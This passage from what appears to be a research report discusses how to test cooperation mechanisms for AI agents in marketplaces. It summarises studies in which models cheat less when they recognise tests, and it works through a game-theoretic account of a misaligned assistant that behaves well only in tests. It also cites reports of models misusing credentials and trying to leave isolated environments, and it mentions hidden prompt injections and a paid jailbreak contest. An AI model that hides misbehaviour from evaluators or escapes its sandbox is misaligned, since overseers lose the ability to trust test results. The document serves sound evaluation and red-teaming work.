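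Tests of cooperation could easily have the same problem. A model may defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma if it treats the game as a test of rationality, but cooperate if it treats it as a test of ethics. Testers could state each objective in turn and report how much the cooperation rate changes.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a small experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, found the more familiar effect, with a model cheating much less when told it was being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The added sentence hints at what the benchmark measures, so these results don't contradict Hsu and Arnesen's finding. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it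 very tentative.

Other work found smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only 5 of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%. The compliance gap is the difference between how readily a model complied when it seemed to be observed and when it didn't.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so testers can't rule this out by reading what it writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open models and found that their internal activity carried information about whether they were in a test. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* cites an Anthropic experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in which suppressing one internal signal associated with being tested moderately increased misaligned behaviour.

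Testers can at least measure how easily a model can recognise a test as a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides software for this that also works with new tests. Anyone who publishes a cooperation benchmark could report this measurement alongside the cooperation rate.

### When more tests don't help

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to work out what a passed test shows if the AI may be acting strategically. In its example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and deploys it for 10,000 uses only if it passes every test. The assistant may be misaligned, meaning that it prefers to write insecure code once deployed.

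The table shows how a misaligned assistant would do. The last row applies their reasoning to an assistant that recognises 1% of real uses and can't tell the rest from tests.

| What the assistant can recognise | How it behaves | Chance of passing all 1,000 tests | Insecure programs in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, since it doesn't act strategically | Writes insecure code 1% of the time | 0.004% | 100 |
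| Nothing | Writes insecure code about once in 1,001 tasks | 37% | 10 |
| Every test | Behaves well only in tests | 100% | 10,000 |
| 1% of real uses | Behaves well except in those uses | 100% | 100 |

The second row is fairly encouraging, because the tests would probably catch the assistant, and if it slipped through it would do much less harm. It chooses the probability *p* of writing insecure code that maximises its chance of passing times what it gains afterwards:

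$$(1-p)^{1000} \times 10{,}000\,p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{1}{1001}$$

This assumes that the assistant gains nothing from behaving well in deployment. If honest work were worth at least a thousandth as much to it as cheating, it would do best never to cheat. A trading agent usually earns something from honest deals, so tests it couldn't distinguish from reality would strongly deter it from cheating.

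In the last row, however, the number of tests makes no difference, because the assistant waits for a sign that never appears in testing. With 1,000 tests, waiting is its best strategy if it can recognise more than about one in 1,000 real uses. In a marketplace, the sign could be an order larger than any tester would place, or a partner with years of public trading history.

The company also has to recognise harm when it happens. Kovařík and colleagues point out that a misaligned AI could choose harm that looks like an honest mistake or that the tests don't detect. For example, a seller's agent might deliver work that passes the marketplace's automatic check but is useless to the buyer.

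An agent's owner could game a test even if the AI itself isn't scheming. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them, and an owner could similarly program an agent to detect a marketplace's admission test and behave better during it. The owner could also submit a well-behaved agent and replace it after it passes.

### Measuring properties one at a time

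Tilli suggests measuring the separate properties that make agents cooperate or fail to, instead of scoring whole games. Her 27 properties, in five groups, include whether an agent keeps its commitments when they put it at a disadvantage, whether it can judge who is trustworthy, and whether it would accept a loss to make others worse off. She distinguishes capabilities from propensities, since an agent that can deceive may rarely do so.

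Researchers would have to measure how strongly an agent has each property and how that property affects interactions. For example, they could test whether an agent keeps its promises by giving it many unrelated tasks in which keeping a promise puts it at a small disadvantage, a large one or none. If it breaks promises at the same level of disadvantage whether it is arranging a delivery, a refund or a meeting, the result is less likely to depend on how one task is described. At least some of the tasks could look like ordinary work, which would make the test harder to recognise.

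The link between properties and outcomes is currently the weaker part of this proposal. An agent that always keeps its promises helps a group of similar agents, but if it can't judge whom to trust, a cheat can exploit it. Some properties also depend on an agent's partners. For example, how exploitable an agent is depends on which attacks its partners know. Tilli acknowledges that results may depend on how researchers define the properties, and she would use simulated games to check whether agents with known properties interact as predicted.

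### Changing incentives to find the reason

Even a test of one property may not show whether an agent cooperates because it values the other agent's success for its own sake or because it expects something in return. The difference matters in a marketplace, because an agent that expects something in return may cheat once nobody can reward or punish it.

Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, propose varying incentives and information until these explanations predict different behaviour. They describe four ways to do this:

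1. Change whether cooperation can pay off later, for instance by telling the agent that future partners will see its choices. If it then cooperates more, it is responding at least partly to self-interest.
2. Offer the other agent a benefit that it can't use to return the favour. A sacrifice to provide this benefit is harder to explain by self-interest.
3. Describe the partner differently without changing how useful it is. If the agent's behaviour changes, it seems to value some partners more than others for their own sake. If nothing changes, the test is inconclusive.
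4. Make the partner more or less useful. If the agent's behaviour doesn't change, self-interest is a poor explanation. If it does change, either explanation could be right.

Each inference depends on an assumption about what the change affects, so Perrault and Wilder recommend combining several of them.

One experiment tested three models in a fictional environment where each agent earned credits for tasks, paid 10 credits a round for upkeep and was shut down if its balance fell below zero. The agent chose between packages that set the tasks or the pay for both itself and another agent.

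GPT-5.6 Sol gave credits for the other agent as much weight as its own when the prompt called that agent its continuation, its fork or an agent with similar goals. It often accepted its own shutdown to give a "continuation" 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for a "fork", although the prompt described both as exact copies of its conversation so far. When future partners would see its choices, it gave more credits and better tasks to others. GLM 5.3 behaved similarly. Claude Fable 5.1 treated almost every partner as generously as itself, and it made little difference whether future partners would see its choices.

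If these results carried over to a marketplace, public records would improve Sol's behaviour but hardly affect Fable's, and an attacker could gain a lot by convincing Sol that the attacker was its continuation. But Sol may treat a "continuation" and a "fork" differently only because of the words. Perrault and Wilder warn that a different framing can change these models' behaviour dramatically. They present the experiment mainly as a method for studying future agents, which they expect to have more stable dispositions.

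They also compared the models' choices with their written reasoning. Sol's reasoning summaries explained little or nothing about several changes in its behaviour. Sol mentioned being in a test or simulation in only 4 of 400 responses, even though about a third of the prompts stated explicitly that it was being evaluated. The fact that a model doesn't mention a test is therefore very weak evidence that it believes the situation is real.

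### Whose incentives are real

Perrault and Wilder could only offer their models fictional credits, and it isn't clear what else would have worked. A model can't receive wages, and nobody knows whether money would motivate one that had a bank account. Perrault and Wilder suggest relying on role-play, offering tasks the model tends to choose, or training it to pursue a fictional currency. They consider it an open question whether training or prompting gives results that generalize better.

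Real money may therefore do little to a model directly, but it has a clear effect on the people around it:

| Party | What it can gain in a real market | How a test can provide this |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Unclear | Points, preferred tasks, or training to want a currency |
| Owner | Profit | Let owners choose and adjust their agents and keep what they earn |
| Attacker | Stolen money or a rival's loss | Pay for successful attacks |
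| Mediator's operator | Fees and bribes | Give attackers a budget for bribes |

An owner who can keep the profits has a reason to rewrite the agent's instructions, switch models or train the agent on its past deals. Telling every model in a simulation to maximise its points reproduces only part of this behaviour, because a real owner can keep searching for better instructions. A test with real stakes should let owners make such changes, or it will underestimate what they do to earn more.

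### Testing where attackers already work

Sun and colleagues propose running existing cooperation techniques on deployed commitment systems, such as blockchains. Bots already compete there for maximal extractable value, so the experimenters would not have to recruit attackers or imagine what they might try. Transactions on public blockchains are also visible, so others could check the results.

Attackers who could steal more elsewhere have little interest in a contract that holds $500, so if it survives for a month, that is almost no evidence that a contract holding $1 million would. The experimenters would also have little control over fees or other traffic, but they could reduce this problem by running two versions at once and randomly assigning participants to one or the other.

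Flashbots' *FRP-38* describes experiments with LLM agents and commitment devices in simulated games. Agents running on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2 played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game and an apple-harvesting game. Commitment devices greatly increased cooperation in the simpler games and had mixed results in the more complex ones. In the harvest game, GPT-4 agents sometimes agreed to contracts that restricted picking in areas full of apples, then picked there anyway and incurred the penalty. No money was at stake and nobody tried to break the devices, so the experiments don't answer the question that Sun and colleagues raised.

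### What a prize can buy

Testers can recruit attackers by paying for successful attacks. Gray Swan (2025) reports a month-long contest with the UK's AI Security Institute in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to carry out harmful actions. About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded, and the prizes totalled $171,800, less than $3 per success. An attacker with a 3.4% chance on each independent attempt would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The contest targeted individual agents, so it is better evidence of what paid attackers can do than of how well a cooperation mechanism resists them.

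A prize attracts only attacks that people expect to cost less than they would win. If an attacker has a chance *q* of finding a flaw, the search costs *c* and the prize is *R*, the search is worthwhile when

$$q \times R > c$$

If a contest offers a $50,000 prize and an attacker has a one in five chance of success, the attacker would spend up to $10,000. If the same flaw would let a thief take $1 million from the live marketplace, the thief would spend up to $200,000 at the same odds. The contest therefore leaves out attacks that cost between $10,000 and $200,000, even if dozens of people take part. The gap is larger if only the first person to report a flaw gets paid, because each participant then has a smaller chance of winning.

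The test also works only if an attacker who finds a flaw would rather claim the prize than steal. Some people would report the flaw out of honesty or fear of prosecution, but a marketplace shouldn't rely on that when theft pays 20 times as much as the prize.

### ARIA's Arena

The largest planned test of this kind is part of Scaling Trust, a programme of nearly £50 million from ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. As of December 2026, ARIA's *Scaling Trust* page describes a physical Arena in the UK where AI agents will run organisations in a small economy. The agents will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products and services. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, and red teams will earn rewards for demonstrating weaknesses. ARIA is building the Arena with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design. ARIA first planned to launch it in the third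 quarter of 2026, according to its funding page, but now expects to open it in early 2027, so there are no results yet.

ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (March 2026) gives more detail, though ARIA may have changed the design since. ARIA planned to set aside £250,000 in prizes each quarter and £1 million for the winner of each season. Agents would receive one score for completing tasks and another for respecting security policies, such as keeping data private. Keeping the scores separate is sensible, since an agent could get a perfect security score by refusing every deal, without doing anything useful.

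But neither score would capture collusion. Two sellers' agents that fix prices can complete their tasks without leaking data, so both agents would score well. The Arena will have real customers, so ARIA could include the prices they pay in the scores. Incentives may also get less attention than security, because ARIA's *Scaling Trust programme thesis* dropped "AI Game Theory" as a core part of the research agenda in February 2026.

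### Consent and bystanders

People whose agents trade in a live test can lose money, so they need to agree to the risk. But the test becomes unrealistic if the agents are told when an attack is coming. The organisers can tell owners what kinds of attack may occur and how much they could lose, without giving dates. They can also leave this warning out of the agents' instructions, and owners would have to agree not to add it themselves.

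People outside the test can't give this consent. An attack on a seller's agent may delay orders from customers who have never heard of the experiment, and messages between agents may contain those customers' personal data. On a public blockchain, an experiment can raise fees for everyone or change the prices at which other people trade.

The agents may cause harm outside the test. Infobae reports that OpenAI's audits caught models using other people's credentials to complete tasks and trying to leave an isolated environment. Organisers should therefore give agents accounts that can't reach anything outside the test, and set money aside to compensate anyone who is still harmed. ARIA planned a Safety Oversight Committee to give independent opinions on the Arena's processes, and it was open to protecting its partner from some legal risks that attackers might create. Participants also need written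 rules on which attacks they may try.

### A staged plan for one marketplace

Suppose a company wants to open a marketplace where AI agents buy and sell translations for small businesses. A mediator program holds each buyer's payment until the seller delivers, and sellers put down a deposit they lose if caught cheating. At full scale, the mediator would hold about $1 million.

The company first writes a threat model:

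- Sellers may deliver worthless text, return under new names or agree on prices.
- An employee may sell buyers' price limits or release payments to an accomplice.
- Outsiders may hide instructions to the agents in documents that they send for translation.
- Any of these attackers may know the rules and the code, practise on copies of the models and spend up to $200,000.

The company leaves out attacks on the bank that holds the money, and says so, to prevent anyone from reading a pass as covering them. It then tests in three stages, with limits that it sets in advance:

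| | Simulation | Paid attackers | Capped pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Agents on several models, and trained attackers | The same agents in a closed copy of the marketplace, and human attackers with their own software | 50 businesses that volunteer |
| Money at risk | None | Attackers' fees and prizes | At most $20,000 |
| Main measures | Gain from cheating; honest agents' earnings with and without the mediator; buyers' prices | Successful attacks and what each cost | Losses, disputes, frauds caught, and prices compared with outside quotes |
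| Continue if | Cheating loses money under every attack found, and the attackers find a flaw planted in a copy | No attack succeeds after the last repair | Three months pass without a breach |
| Stop if | Honest agents earn less with the mediator than without it | An attack reaches anything outside the copy | Losses exceed $5,000, an outsider is harmed, or staff can't explain a payment within a day |

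Someone who doesn't profit from the launch should have the power to stop the pilot. The simulation should vary the wording and the stated objectives, since either can change how models behave.

Suppose that the paid attackers make 300 attempts to steal the mediator's money and all of them fail. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the highest value of *p* that is consistent with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

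$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

The true success rate could therefore still be about 1%. If a breach costs $1 million, the expected loss could be as high as 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 per attempt. After 100 attempts at that rate, the chance of at least one breach would be 63%. To lower the upper bound on expected loss to $10 per attempt, the company would need about 300,000 failed attempts in a row. At $50 per attempt, that would cost $15 million, 15 times the cost of a breach.

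Even the 1% bound is unreliable against attackers who adapt, because it applies only to attempts like those in the test. Suppose that one of 1,000 possible hidden instructions makes the mediator release its money, and the testers try 300 of them at random. They have a 70% chance of missing the one that works. An attacker who tries all 1,000 will find it, and can then reuse it with near-certain success until someone fixes the flaw.

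The attempts in the test may not be independent either. If ten people each try 30 variations on their own idea, the company has learned little more than that ten ideas failed. After only ten independent failures, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 26%.

The company can partly correct for this by counting campaigns instead of attempts. In each campaign, a separate team gets $10,000 and several weeks to adapt its attack, and a success at any point counts as one breach. If 20 independent campaigns all fail, the chance that a similar campaign succeeds is below about 14% at 95% confidence. This bound is higher than 1%, but it applies to an attacker who learns. It still doesn't cover the thieves in the company's threat model who spend $200,000.

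Limiting the money at risk is therefore more useful than adding attempts. If the pilot can never hold more than $20,000, a thief can't steal more than that, even with an attack that always works. The company can keep the full amount in reserve to repay every volunteer. It can also offer $25,000 for a working attack, so that reporting a flaw pays more than using it.

A patient thief might keep the flaw secret until the marketplace holds $1 million, just as the AI behaves well until it is sure it has been deployed. The company can make waiting less attractive by raising the prize whenever it raises the cap, since a thief who waits could lose the prize to somebody else. It should also run new campaigns before each increase in the cap, because more money makes more expensive attacks worthwhile.

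The pilot can measure how often the marketplace catches fraud, which is hard to simulate. The company could order 100 translations from confederates who deliver worthless text, and count how many the marketplace catches. If it catches 60, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 50%. At that rate, the earlier deterrence condition requires a deposit of more than twice what a seller gains from a fraud, or more than $400 for a $200 fraud. Real cheats may be better at hiding than the confederates, in which case the deposit would have to be larger.

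The company can also use Perrault and Wilder's method with real orders. It randomly selects half of the orders and tells sellers' agents that future buyers won't see the results. If the agents deliver worse work on those orders, their good behaviour depends on the records, and the company has to protect the records from fake ratings before it grows.

### Reporting the results

Companies often publish a model card with an AI model, which describes its purpose, tests and limitations. Tewolde proposes a similar mechanism card for cooperation mechanisms. For the translation marketplace, it might contain the following:

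| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Requirements | The marketplace can check deliveries, and sellers can afford deposits |
| Formal guarantee | Fraud doesn't pay if the gain is less than the deposit times the chance of detection; this assumes an honest operator |
| Implementation | Versions of the mediator program, the models and their instructions |
| Performance | Earnings of honest buyers and sellers, with and without the mediator |
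| Observed failures | Each successful attack, what it cost, who lost money and whether a repair held |

Such a card would help a designer see when a mechanism doesn't fit. For example, a marketplace for business advice may have no reliable way to check deliveries, so the guarantee above would not apply.

The card should also state what the attackers could see, how much they could spend and how much they could win. Otherwise, a mechanism that nobody has seriously attacked could look safer on its card than one that survived 20 paid campaigns after several repairs. The company should report a successful attack immediately, but it can withhold the details until it has repaired the flaw, because publishing them may help thieves. When the company changes the models or the mediator program, it should mark the old results as out of date and repeat the paid attacks.
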